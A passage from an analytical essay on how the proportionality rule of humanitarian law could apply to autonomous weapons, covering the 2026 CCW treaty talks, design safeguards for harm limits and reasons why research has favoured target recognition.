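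Gallego worries that the revision will shorten testing or reduce the room for human judgement. Shorter testing would especially weaken the American position, because commanders learn from testing what the weapon is likely to do. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Hegseth had already ordered in January that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. If the law becomes the main limit on use, more depends on whether commanders can apply it.

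### The ICRC's demand to assess every possible strike

The ICRC agrees with the United States that people, not machines, must apply the law, but it reaches a much stricter conclusion. In its view, the user must complete the legal assessment by the time the weapon is activated, and so must be satisfied that "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, allowing for every reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances.

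Whether a strike is proportionate can depend on what counts as one attack. The ICRC concedes that views differ, and proposes that each engagement of a particular target is a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Suppose a commander releases a weapon at night over ten enemy tanks, nine in open country and one beside the apartment block. Striking the tank beside the block would probably cause five civilian casualties, and striking the others would cause none. If the whole release is one attack, the commander weighs those casualties against ten tanks, but on the ICRC's view the commander must weigh them against one. Under the invented limit of four casualties per tank used earlier, the release as a whole would be well within the limit, but the strike beside the block would exceed it.

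According to the ICRC, when loitering munitions attack several radars as part of a single assault on an air-defence system, the user may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole assault. This would probably not apply to strikes on ten tanks that merely happen to be in the same sector. A designer who thought proportionality could be judged across all of a weapon's strikes together could build one that kept a running total of expected casualties. Under the ICRC's view, the weapon needs a limit that applies to each strike, or a map that keeps it away from places such as apartment blocks.

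The same requirement limits how long the weapon may stay active. If a commander could not justify a strike after a foreseeable change in the crossing plan, they must set the weapon to switch off before that change.

The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. If they cannot, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched". Such a backup is difficult to engineer, because a timer cannot detect a change of plan at headquarters and the enemy may jam a data link.

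The ICRC would not accept a weapon's speed as an excuse for failing to take a precaution. If an attacker could feasibly use a different weapon that lets a person stop the strike, the duty to minimise harm may require using it. This gives designers a reason to build in a way for people to intervene, even where the law doesn't expressly require one.

Limiting "all possible strikes" to those that are reasonably foreseeable brings the standard closer to the ordinary test of the reasonable commander, applied to many strikes at once. Without that limit, it might sound like a standard that no weapon could meet. The main difficulty is that the commander still has to decide whether five casualties would be excessive for the tenth tank, and the ICRC offers no more guidance on this than anyone else does.

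Its recommended treaty would mostly avoid the proportionality question by confining autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. This resembles Zając's most cautious option. The designer would have to keep the weapon inside such an area, and the user would have to keep civilians out. If any civilians entered, the weapon should no longer be active.

The CCW's rules on mines, amended in 1996, set a precedent by including fencing and monitoring to protect civilians. Armies can take these measures around a minefield or an air base, and ships at sea often have little need for them. In a city they would usually be impossible, so the restriction would rule out autonomous weapons in much of modern ground warfare. The ICRC intends that result, but a state that expects to fight in cities has reason to resist it.

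### The changes of summer 2026

The chair circulated a draft of the group's final report in July 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and asked states to keep several parts, including a ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

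The ICRC also proposed adding a ban on weapons that people trigger by their presence and a rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The December text had restricted use to "military objects", a looser phrase that the ICRC treats as an earlier form of the limit on targets. Both additions mainly serve distinction. A tank is a military objective by nature wherever it is parked, so the tank beside the apartment block would have remained a permitted target. The ICRC did not propose confining the weapons to places without civilians in this draft.

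The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. On the Thursday, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland called the revised draft a minimum basis and warned against diluting it further. France, Canada and South Korea said they could accept it as it stood. The US delegate praised the chair's work but said that the draft had to state legal principles accurately and make clear which provisions were not law.

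American and Russian diplomats then rewrote much of it on the final day, in a meeting closed to observers. Each side brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up, 谭 reports. The two sides removed requirements that the systems work predictably and reliably, that users take ethics into account, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. The group adopted the result by consensus.

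The last of these deletions removed the most direct protection for proportionality. A person who reviews a target shortly before the strike can judge whether destroying it is still worth the expected harm. But taken literally, a requirement to review every target would make human approval a condition of each strike, so states that want autonomous weapons were never likely to accept it.

The American position, however, needs predictability as much as the ICRC's does, because a commander cannot judge the harm from a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. The US delegate's point about accuracy offers a possible defence, since a state may think predictability desirable without accepting it as a legal duty. The Washington Post found that Directive 3000.09 contained provisions similar to the deleted ones, which suggests that the United States had been willing to impose them on itself. That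 assurance is weaker now that the directive is under revision.

At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report, saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. It also wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Under that approach, a designer in one country could leave the proportionality judgement to the commander who activates the weapon, a designer in another could fix it in software years earlier, and both could claim that a human was in control.

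### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that the figure was over 70 by August 2026. At the Review Conference in November it counted 98, but this included states that were merely open to a binding instrument.

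The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. According to Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over the week. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the main verbs and nouns were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words, and a new sentence suggested that the protocol would chiefly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included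 a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone from the text by half past three.

The members agreed instead that the expert group would spend 2027 and 2028 trying to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will decide afterwards whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk.

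The lost phrase matters for proportionality because a rule that keeps autonomous weapons away from civilians would be such a restriction. An instrument that only codified existing law could repeat the ban on excessive harm without changing what designers must do. The new mandate does not exclude stricter rules, but Russia or the United States can veto them.

Stop Killer Robots wants an instrument that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and makes the draft's other measures binding. In *Box IV*, its March statement to the experts, the group asked them to delete words that separate testing, legal reviews and training from states' legal obligations. That change would help with proportionality even if the instrument never defined "excessive", because commanders depend on test results to foresee harm.

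Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind neither country unless that country joined.

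## What a design would have to contain

Designers have no definition of "excessive" from the treaty talks, so they have to base a specification on existing law and the earlier attempts. Those attempts divide the work between people and software in different ways.

### Who performs each step

| Design | Expected harm | Military advantage | Whether the harm is excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US method | Analysts or software | Commander | Commander, with a threshold for higher approval |
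| Arkin's governor | Software | A person enters a score | Software applies a table that people wrote |
| Dutch model | Software trained on people's ratings | The same, or a commander | Software applies the threshold p |
| Zając's price tag | The weapon | Staff, for each class of target | Staff set a limit and the weapon applies it |

Every one of these designs that automates the excessiveness judgement relies on a number or table that people have supplied. The harm estimate also depends on human inputs, such as population densities, but someone can check those by counting. A designer cannot determine by counting how many deaths destroying a tank is worth. Military advantage is partly factual, since an analyst can find out how much fuel a depot holds, but the value of destroying the fuel depends on what the commander intends to do next.

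In Gisel's record of a 2016 expert meeting, some of the experts confirmed that armed forces have for years used a matrix that ranks harm and advantage as low, medium or high, or gives them figures. Arkin's table is therefore closer to military practice than its invented values suggest. However, some combinations in a military matrix require a higher commander to decide, and many of the experts thought such tools should support commanders' decisions, not replace them.

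States seem to agree that the law lets people use autonomous functions to inform, support and carry out parts of these judgements, but not without limit, Bruun and colleagues found. Participants in their 2022 workshop added that users would have to be willing to express their values as numbers. If a weapon is going to act on such numbers, its design should at least meet these requirements:

1. The harm estimate gives the probability of different outcomes.
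2. The value of each target has an expiry time.
3. A named person sets the limit on harm.
4. The weapon does not attack if an essential input is missing.
5. People can cancel an attack, and the weapon checks again before firing.
6. The system keeps a running total of harm across strikes.
7. Its records allow someone to review each decision.

### The estimate, the value and the limit

The US method produces a casualty figure but not its probability. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article mainly about US military practice, argues that analysts should tell decision-makers about uncertainties and alternative explanations. A weapon's software could similarly report "a 90 per cent chance of no deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 40" instead of "four deaths".

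*Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, distinguishes whether harm is foreseeable from how likely it is. Unexploded cluster bomblets can foreseeably injure civilians, but the likelihood depends on how many fail to explode and where they land. By law, an attacker must consider all reasonably foreseeable harm, but may give less weight to harm that is less likely.

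The design needs to check doubt about the target's identity separately from proportionality. Suppose the software assigns a 95 per cent probability that a building is a command post and a 5 per cent probability that it is a family home. It should not multiply the family's deaths by 5 per cent and add the result to the incidental harm. If it did, a target's high military value could justify an attack despite weak identification, which the duty to verify targets does not allow.

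The expiry time would build Zając's "expiry date" into the software. If the commander sets the value of the tank beside the apartment block to expire at the planned crossing time, the weapon will hold its fire on Wednesday even if nobody remembers to recall it. The value could still be wrong in the hours between the change of plan and the expiry, so headquarters also needs a way to withdraw it early. After expiry, the software should treat the target as having no value until someone enters a new one.

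The law sets no maximum age for the value. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States and the United Kingdom accept that people may exercise judgement well before a strike if the technology and circumstances allow. Others think the judgement must be reasonably close in time to the attack. The commander would have to choose an expiry time based on the plan. A value that depends on one river crossing should expire much sooner than a general value for enemy tanks.

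The weapon's mission file should identify the person who approved the limit on harm, the targets and area the limit covers, and the reasons for it. Planning an attack is usually shared work, and according to Bruun and colleagues, the United States has argued that different people within a command may carry out different precautions. Dividing the work is a sensible way to gather information, but if several offices contribute to the limit, each can later say that another office chose it.

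A senior commander may be the best person to give approval. Several of the experts in Quebec thought that higher commanders had more experience, more staff and a broader view, and were less exposed to battlefield stress. Others replied that senior commanders would still lack criteria for the decision. Gisel also records that in some coalitions, forces without a casualty threshold carried out missions that would have required higher approval in another country's forces. Allies could similarly avoid a strict limit in one country's weapon by using another country's weapon for the mission.

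### Missing inputs and cancelled attacks

Software can easily treat "no information about civilians" as "no civilians". The NATO-led force in Afghanistan had a rule against making this assumption. Gillard notes that its August 2010 directive required commanders to determine that no civilians were present and prohibited strikes if they could not assess the risk. A weapon could apply the same prohibition whenever its population data were missing or too old.

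Some gaps in the weapon's data need not stop an attack. If the weapon has no wind data, it can assume the worst plausible wind and enlarge the danger area. It could also assume that an unobserved cellar is full of people, but near a large building that assumption would usually rule out the attack anyway.

Losing a data link may also remove the justification for an attack. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator and other intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, the camera alone may not be enough, and the drone may have to withdraw. Bruun and colleagues found broad agreement that programmers might be able to encode doubt in this way, but that doing so should supplement human judgement as a safeguard, not replace it.

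The rule has a military drawback, because an enemy who knows about it can protect targets by jamming the link. Commanders will want exceptions, especially to help troops under fire, whom some armies already exempt from needing higher approval. Any exception a commander allows should be in the mission file before launch, with its own limit on harm.

The duty to cancel an attack requires a check shortly before the weapon fires, and a way for people to stop it. With some missiles, the attack could still be cancelled after launch. Devitt imagines a child walking into a targeted building while the projectile is in flight, and suggests that a projectile able to abort by itself could prevent the harm. The projectile would also need somewhere safe to come down.

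The final check should cover military advantage as well as harm. All the experts in Quebec agreed that the attacker must assess proportionality last, or repeat the assessment at the end, because precautions can change the advantage. Gisel notes that striking a building at night may endanger fewer civilians, but there may also be fewer enemy fighters inside.

### Two hundred strikes

Suppose a weapon has a limit of five expected civilian deaths per strike. It finds a target beside a building that is probably empty. There is a 90 per cent chance that nobody will die and a 10 per cent chance that 40 people are sheltering inside and will all be killed. The expected figure is:

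(0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 40) = 4

The strike passes. In the treaty, however, "expected" means what the attacker could foresee, while a statistical expected value is an average. A commander who reads "expected deaths: 4" may imagine four people dying, which cannot happen in this example.

Over 200 such strikes, about 20 would be expected to kill 40 people each, for an expected total of 800 deaths. If each building's chance is independent of the others, the total has about a 95 per cent chance of falling between 480 and 1,120. It is also slightly more likely than not that at least one of the first seven strikes will kill 40 people.

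A designer could add a limit on the chance of very high casualties, for example by barring any strike with more than a 2 per cent chance of killing 20 or more civilians. President Obama set a precedent for limiting the chance of harm instead of the average in May 2013, when he announced that US forces would make no lethal strike against a terrorist without "near-certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. The White House later said that this standard did not apply to the bombing of Iraq and Syria, as Dilanian (2014) reported in *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria*.

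By itself, the 2 per cent cap would stop all 200 strikes. But suppose the weapon can watch each building for an hour first, and that this reveals the people in nine out of ten occupied buildings, with no false alarms. It would detect people in 18 of the 20 occupied buildings and not strike beside them. It could strike beside the other 182 buildings, two of which would be occupied. The chance of killing 40 people would fall to about 1.1 per cent per strike, which is within the cap.

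| Rule | Strikes made | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5 expected deaths per strike | 200 | 800 |
| The same limit and the 2% cap, without extra observation | 0 | 0 |
| The same limit and the 2% cap, with an hour's observation | 182 | 80 |
| The limit of 5 and a total of 100 expected deaths | 25 | 100 |

In this example, 200 hours of observation prevents 720 expected deaths but means forgoing 18 strikes. If the observation is feasible, the duty to take precautions may already require it. Under the limit of five, the weapon's operators had no reason to carry it out.

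The cap would not prevent smaller, more certain harm. A strike that is sure to kill exactly four civilians meets both the limit of five and the 2 per cent cap, but 200 such strikes would also kill 800, and only a limit on total deaths across strikes would prevent that.

A limit on total expected deaths also has drawbacks. If the limit were 100, the weapon would stop after 25 strikes, however important the remaining targets were. Because the software adds up estimates, there would also be a 46 per cent chance that actual deaths exceeded 100. Counting actual deaths would be better, but somebody would have to find out how many people each strike had killed before the next one could begin.

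The calculation also assumes that the errors are unrelated, which may be false if every estimate uses the same population data. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that displaced families have moved into all 200 buildings and a 90 per cent chance that all the buildings are empty. The expected number of deaths is still 800, but the actual number will be either zero or 8,000. Neither the limit per strike nor the 2 per cent cap would pause the attacks after the first strike that kills 40 people, so the system should then pause every weapon that relies on the same data until someone has checked the cause.

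### Whether the law counts strikes together

Gillard takes a view close to the ICRC's, that separate strikes should be assessed together only if the advantage of one depends on the others or on a larger operation. The commander may therefore have to weigh all 800 expected deaths against the advantage of disabling an air-defence network, but must judge each strike separately if the targets are 200 unrelated tanks.

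Gillard insists that both sides of the comparison cover the same set of strikes. Otherwise, an attacker could weigh the advantage of disabling the whole network against only the four deaths expected from each strike, using the same advantage to justify harm 200 times. Software that keeps a running total therefore needs a person to specify which strikes belong to the same attack.

In the *Kupreškić* case in 2000, trial judges at the ICTY suggested that cumulative harm might make a series of attacks unlawful if most of them fell in the grey area between lawful and unlawful. Gillard finds little, if any, support for this and considers it counter-intuitive that individually lawful attacks could together break the rule. The suggestion is less strange when applied to doubtful attacks, which the judges had in mind. An army that makes hundreds of doubtful attacks has probably made some unlawful ones,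 even if nobody can identify them. This is a reason to investigate the attacks or lower the limit, but it does not prove that the whole series was disproportionate.

Existing law deals with part of the problem in other ways. Gillard says that repeated high civilian harm may show that the attacker is not taking the required precautions. Article 57(1) also requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, a broader duty than one limited to individual attacks. Earlier damage can also change how much weight later harm carries. If previous strikes have damaged a town's water treatment plants, damage to another matters more than it would have at the start, so the weapon's harm values need updating even if its casualty total is low.

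Lubell and Cohen (2020) argue in *Strategic Proportionality* that these rules leave a gap, because every attack in a war can be proportionate and the war can still kill an intolerable number of civilians. They propose a further principle requiring states to keep weighing a war's overall harm against its strategic objectives. They draw on general principles and state practice to argue that this should be law, but they don't claim that it already is.

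For now, a fixed casualty total would mostly be a matter of policy. It would work best if the weapon stopped on reaching the total and a commander then reviewed the campaign. If headquarters presented 100 deaths as an allowance, officers might come to treat the total as permission, as they could with a limit on each strike.

### Records and legal review

Technologically advanced armed forces usually document their targeting decisions. Gisel reports that some of the experts in Quebec wanted states to publish these records after a war, while others feared that future enemies would exploit them. For an autonomous weapon, the records should include the attacks it rejected and the reason for each rejection, so that a reviewer can tell whether the proportionality limit ever prevented a strike.

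The records could also test the harm estimate. In the example, the software predicted that about 20 of the 200 strikes would each kill 40 people. If investigators found that 35 strikes had done so, bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation, assuming that the errors were unrelated.

Some testing has to happen before the weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of an ordinary bomb can leave most proportionality questions to the commander who will use it. If a weapon has a built-in limit on harm, they also need to examine how its software applies that limit. Devitt wants to make these reviews more systematic by asking what a weapon can know and whether that knowledge justifies its actions.

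Reviewers could begin by changing one input to a simulated attack at a time. Increasing the expected harm should never make a rejected attack acceptable, and increasing the military advantage should never make an acceptable attack forbidden. The second check would have exposed the reversed formula in the Dutch group's drone simulation. Reviewers could also delete the population data, let a target's value expire or jam the data link, and count how often the weapon still fires. To test the running total, they could cut contact between several weapons and see whether their combined strikes exceed it.

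Testing the harm estimate takes more data. Where the software gives a 10 per cent chance of civilian deaths, deaths should occur in about one case in ten. If they occurred in 20 out of 100 such cases, the estimate would almost certainly be too low. Reviewers need reliable records of the outcomes of real strikes to make this comparison. In a mock town, reviewers decide how many people are in the cellars, so the result would depend on their assumptions about how civilians behave in war.

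Reviewers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, under conditions like those of actual use, to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon wrongly fires in fewer than one case in 1,000. Bruun and colleagues point out that the law sets no maximum failure rate, so reviewers would also have to decide whether one in 1,000 was low enough.

Commanders will also rely on the review when they judge an attack. A test report giving only average accuracy would leave out most of what participants in Bruun and colleagues' workshop thought a user should know, such as how the surroundings could interfere with the weapon and when the user can intervene.

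No test could establish that a limit of five deaths is right, since experts disagree widely about such numbers. Tests also could not show that a future commander will enter an honest value for a target or withdraw it when the plan changes. The enemy may also supply false data instead of cutting the link. Devitt gives the example of a surveillance feed that had been reliable until it was intercepted. Reviewers can test the weapon against known methods of deception, but the enemy may use a new one.

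The approval should specify the software version, the types of surroundings and the range of limits that the reviewers tested. A weapon that passed with a limit of five in open country would need another review before anyone used it with a limit of 20 in a city.

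## Why distinction has drawn more attention

Few engineers have tried to build anything that would meet those requirements. The literature only partly supports the view that writers on autonomous weapons have overlooked proportionality and concentrated on distinction.

### How often writers mention each rule

Lawyers and ethicists often bring up proportionality, and Zając notes that they frequently call it one of the hardest rules for an autonomous weapon to follow. Kwik and colleagues name distinction and proportionality as the usual examples of rules that AI supposedly could never apply. But writers can feature the rule prominently without examining it closely. The Australian Human Rights Commission gives proportionality its own section in *Human Rights and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), where it argues that software cannot evaluate every situation in a war or understand the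 value of a human life. In the same section, it calls an attack proportionate if its advantages outweigh its harms, although the treaty forbids only excessive harm.

Descriptions of the debate differ on its focus. In *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014), Heather Roff wrote that much of the argument was about whether machines could respect noncombatant immunity, the ban on attacking civilians that is central to distinction. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality* (2015), Roff wrote that much of the debate concerned both proportionality and distinction. Both were passing remarks in articles on other subjects, so neither measures the attention each rule received. The later article is about the separate proportionality rule in the law on going to war.

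*Working Towards Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Pekarev, 2021), a review of the ethical literature, comes closest to measuring this difference in attention. Pekarev searched a large database of academic journals and narrowed 274 results to 41 articles published between 2015 and 2020. Each article scored 1 for every concern it mentioned at least once and 0 for every concern it did not. The principles of humanitarian law appeared in 33 articles, ahead of responsibility in 28 and life-and-death decisions in 27. Pekarev adds that the articles mentioned distinction more than any other principle, but gives no separate figures for distinction and proportionality. Such figures would reveal little, because an article that listed proportionality once in a footnote would score the same as one devoted to it.

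*Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2020) analysed 43 documents connected with the 2018 treaty talks, including working papers, national statements and press interviews. It put the principles of humanitarian law under a single code, so it cannot separate distinction from proportionality either.

Simple counts in four documents whose titles name neither rule give a mixed picture:

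| Document | What the count covers | Distinction | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC position paper | Uses of the word in the executive summary | 1 | 1 |
| The same paper | Pages on the rule, from the contents list | About 4 | About 2 |
| Kwik and colleagues, 2022 | Uses of the word in the first two sections | 5 | 7 |
| Guiding principles from the treaty talks, 2019 | Uses of the word | 0 | 0 |
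| Draft treaty text, December 2025 | A separate prohibition | Yes | No |

Four documents are far too few to represent the literature, and word counts can mislead. The ICRC's executive summary mentions each rule once, but the difficulties it singles out both concern distinction: objects that become military targets only through their use, and people whose status changes quickly. The categories also overlap. Additional Protocol I classes a disproportionate attack as one type of indiscriminate attack, so a writer who worries about "indiscriminate" weapons may have either rule in mind.

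The model by Kwik and colleagues has formulas for weighing and minimising harm but none for recognising a lawful target. They assume somebody else will supply that function, as Arkin did. The few designers who have tried to put the law into software have therefore worked mainly on harm and advantage. The much larger effort around them, including tests, data and products, has not extended to proportionality. Martin finds a similar gap in legal scholarship, where writers have discussed at length whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law but have paid too little attention to how the law might need to change.

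Writers mention proportionality often, and probably mention distinction only somewhat more often. The difference is much greater in what people have built and tested.

### Engineers can measure recognition

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes the main task of distinction as fairly straightforward object recognition when an army wants to destroy enemy equipment in a war between states. Engineers can work on this by photographing tanks and lorries, labelling the pictures and counting how many a program gets wrong. Different teams can then compare their results.

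Nobody has an equivalent set of labels for proportionality. In the experiment with the headquarters and the air base, academics largely agreed on the targets but not on how many deaths to accept. A developer could make a program look very good or very bad by choosing which academics' numbers to test it against.

The difference in measurability is well documented, but the claim that it has steered research towards distinction is an inference, because no survey appears to have asked engineers why they chose their projects. The inference is plausible, and a second inference, about military incentives, strengthens it. An autonomous weapon must recognise targets to be useful, since an army does not want to waste missiles on trees and tractors. An army therefore has a military reason to pay for recognition even if it cares nothing about the law. Software that judges whether harm is excessive, by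 contrast, can only stop attacks that the weapon would otherwise have made.

Distinction involves more than recognising targets, however. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that may mistakenly attack heavy construction vehicles nearby. The article holds that using the weapon there could still be lawful, depending partly on whether the risk to civilians outweighs the military advantage.

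Sassòli (2014) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* that a weapon would need constant updates about military advantage both to apply the proportionality rule and to determine what counts as a military objective. Engineers who measure only how well a program recognises objects have therefore left out a hard part of distinction as well as proportionality.

Lawyers may write more about distinction simply because there is more law on it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports that nearly a third of the rules in the ICRC's study of customary humanitarian law involve distinction.

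### The order of the tests

In the targeting cycle that Kwik and colleagues use, staff check that a target is lawful before choosing a weapon and judging whether the harm would be excessive. This order gives both sides of the debate a reason to start with distinction. If a weapon cannot tell a tank from a bus, a critic need not ask whether it could weigh the deaths of bus passengers against the value of destroying a tank.

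Although distinction comes before proportionality, researchers can work on proportionality without solving distinction first. Arkin's assumption about recognition let him go straight to proportionality, and others could have done the same. The order explains why people start with distinction better than it explains why so few go on to proportionality.

Distinction may draw more attention partly because people focus on the weapon and overlook the planning behind an attack. *The Strategic Robot Problem* criticises the debate for ignoring how armed forces generate military objectives and follow a targeting process, and Kwik and colleagues cite the researcher Merel Ekelhof for a similar criticism. Recognition happens at the weapon, when its sensors detect a vehicle, whereas military advantage depends on goals that a commander set earlier at a headquarters. Somebody who pictures a robot facing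 a possible target will naturally ask what its sensors can detect, and may never think about the commander's plan.

The advantage of one strike can also depend on other strikes. Van den Boogaard notes that if one autonomous weapon achieves what a whole operation was meant to achieve, the remaining attacks lose some of their value. For example, aircraft may need a gap in the enemy's radar cover that destroying either of two radars would open. Once the first radar is gone, the advantage of attacking the second, which stands among houses, may no longer justify the expected harm, even though the second weapon's camera would show the same radar as before. Van den Boogaard thinks that passing such information between weapons and headquarters could reduce civilian harm, but researchers cannot study this in a laboratory with one robot and a set of photographs.

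### Legal doctrine and empty seas

The United States and the ICRC hold that people, not machines, must apply the law. In a reply to Crootof on Völkerrechtsblog, Arendt writes that a system's inability to analyse proportionality does not necessarily make it illegal. On this view, designers have no duty to build a machine that judges whether harm is excessive.

The doctrine that people must make proportionality judgements is well documented, but it applies equally to distinction. The ICRC includes whether an object is a military objective among the judgements that people must make. If doctrine alone determined what engineers built, they would have had as little reason to work on recognising targets as on weighing harm. The doctrine has probably mattered because it gave armed forces a respectable reason to leave out the weighing of harm, which they did not need for other purposes.

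A stronger reason is that armed forces mostly use these weapons where few civilians are at risk. The ICRC reports that they typically direct autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, use most of them only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and have a person supervise almost all of them in real time. Kwik and colleagues observe that a system may skip the proportionality and minimisation tests if it will operate only among military objects. For example, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship on the open sea has to distinguish a missile from an airliner, but there are seldom bystanders whose expected harm must be weighed against the advantage of destroying the missile.

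This explanation has the strongest evidence, and it accounts for the difference in attention between the two rules. But it is becoming less true, because the ICRC reports that armed forces are developing autonomous weapons for more types of targets and situations, including loitering munitions for attack. Designers who could once assume a weapon would be used at sea with no civilians nearby may soon have to address proportionality for weapons used in towns.

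The politics of the debate may have slowed the search for a solution to the proportionality problem. Opponents such as the Australian Human Rights Commission treat the difficulty of proportionality as an objection to the weapons, and a group that wants a ban has little reason to help solve the problem. Defenders often propose keeping the weapons away from civilians, which makes a solution less urgent. Both positions are documented, but their effect on research is inferred. Defenders also have a reason to seek a solution, since Zając argues that nobody can make a compelling moral case for autonomous weapons without an answer to proportionality. That argument led him to propose price tags for tanks, but few other defenders have made such detailed proposals.

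### Secret numbers and a quiet Pentagon

Outsiders who want to work on proportionality lack much of the information they need. Zając notes that the exact details of methods for estimating harm are often classified. Most of the publicly known casualty thresholds that armies have used became public only because former officials described them or reporters uncovered them.

Governments also have a political reason to avoid discussing proportionality. A defence minister who announced that destroying a tank was worth four civilian deaths would be asked which civilians he or she was willing to see killed. The same minister could present a new sensor that recognised tanks 99 per cent of the time as a success. No government document appears to give embarrassment as a reason for silence, so this explanation is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

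Arkin's experience gives some idea of how the Pentagon received this kind of work. He told Communications of the ACM that the project was "a hard sell". When he brought up robot ethics at an Army meeting on research strategy, he was surprised that nobody laughed him out of the room. His eventual grant was far smaller than any he had previously received from the Defense Department, and he thought its size might reflect the department's enthusiasm. He said that researchers get little or no feedback after handing in a project, and he did not know whether anyone planned to use his results.

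This is weak evidence about proportionality in particular. Arkin's governor covered other rules too, so any lack of enthusiasm applied to the whole idea of ethical software. Arkin described the silence as normal and thought that officials might be interested because they kept talking to him. The Pentagon has since become more willing to fund the subject. One of DARPA's ASIMOV contracts was worth more than 25 times Arkin's grant, although it pays for benchmarks, not a weapon.

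### Minab and Gaza

The public may also find it easier to see that an attack hit the wrong target than that it caused too much harm around the right one. On 28 February 2026, for example, a US strike hit the wrong target, a girls' school in Minab, and killed at least 120 children. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, says that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI.

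The United States had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven, an intelligence platform made by Palantir, to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence.

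The painted walls and the football pitch are enough to show what went wrong, even to someone who doesn't know the American war plan. If the site had still been a working headquarters and the school had stood next door, the same children might have died, but an outsider judging the strike would have had to know how many deaths the commanders expected and what they hoped to gain. Both facts would probably be secret. The government could reply that the target was lawful and important, and few outsiders could check.

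It was hard to learn how the error happened, even after it was clear that there had been one. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were pressing for the results of the investigation to be published. The same week, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had for months held off ordering a standard review of the intelligence. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections. The administration had still not admitted responsibility, although some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the strike was American.

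Minab is a single case and therefore weak evidence. The number of dead children would have drawn attention whatever the cause, and reporters also covered the official silence. Minab also cannot explain scholars' earlier focus on distinction, since the articles in Pekarev's review appeared between 2015 and 2020. At most, it illustrates a difference that may have influenced people for much longer.

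Press coverage of the war in Gaza is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Reports of the Israeli army's casualty limits drew wide attention, even though they mainly concerned harm around targets that the army considered lawful. The public could evidently see a problem of proportionality, but this was because insiders had given reporters a number. Readers could find a limit of 20 civilian deaths shocking without knowing what a particular militant's death would contribute to the campaign.

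The explanation therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that outsiders find it hard to identify excessive harm until someone reveals how much harm the attackers had agreed to accept. If so, secrecy deprives researchers of data and also removes the evidence that would make the public ask about proportionality.

### Whether the imbalance is justified

Some of the imbalance in attention is sensible, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff cite feedback that misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents. If weapons stay in places without civilians, better recognition will save more lives than a program for weighing civilian harm, which would rarely be needed there.

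The feedback about misidentification is less decisive than it looks, because it came from operations in which people had already estimated the harm and decided to accept it. Deaths that a commander expected and approved would probably not be recorded as incidents, however many there were.

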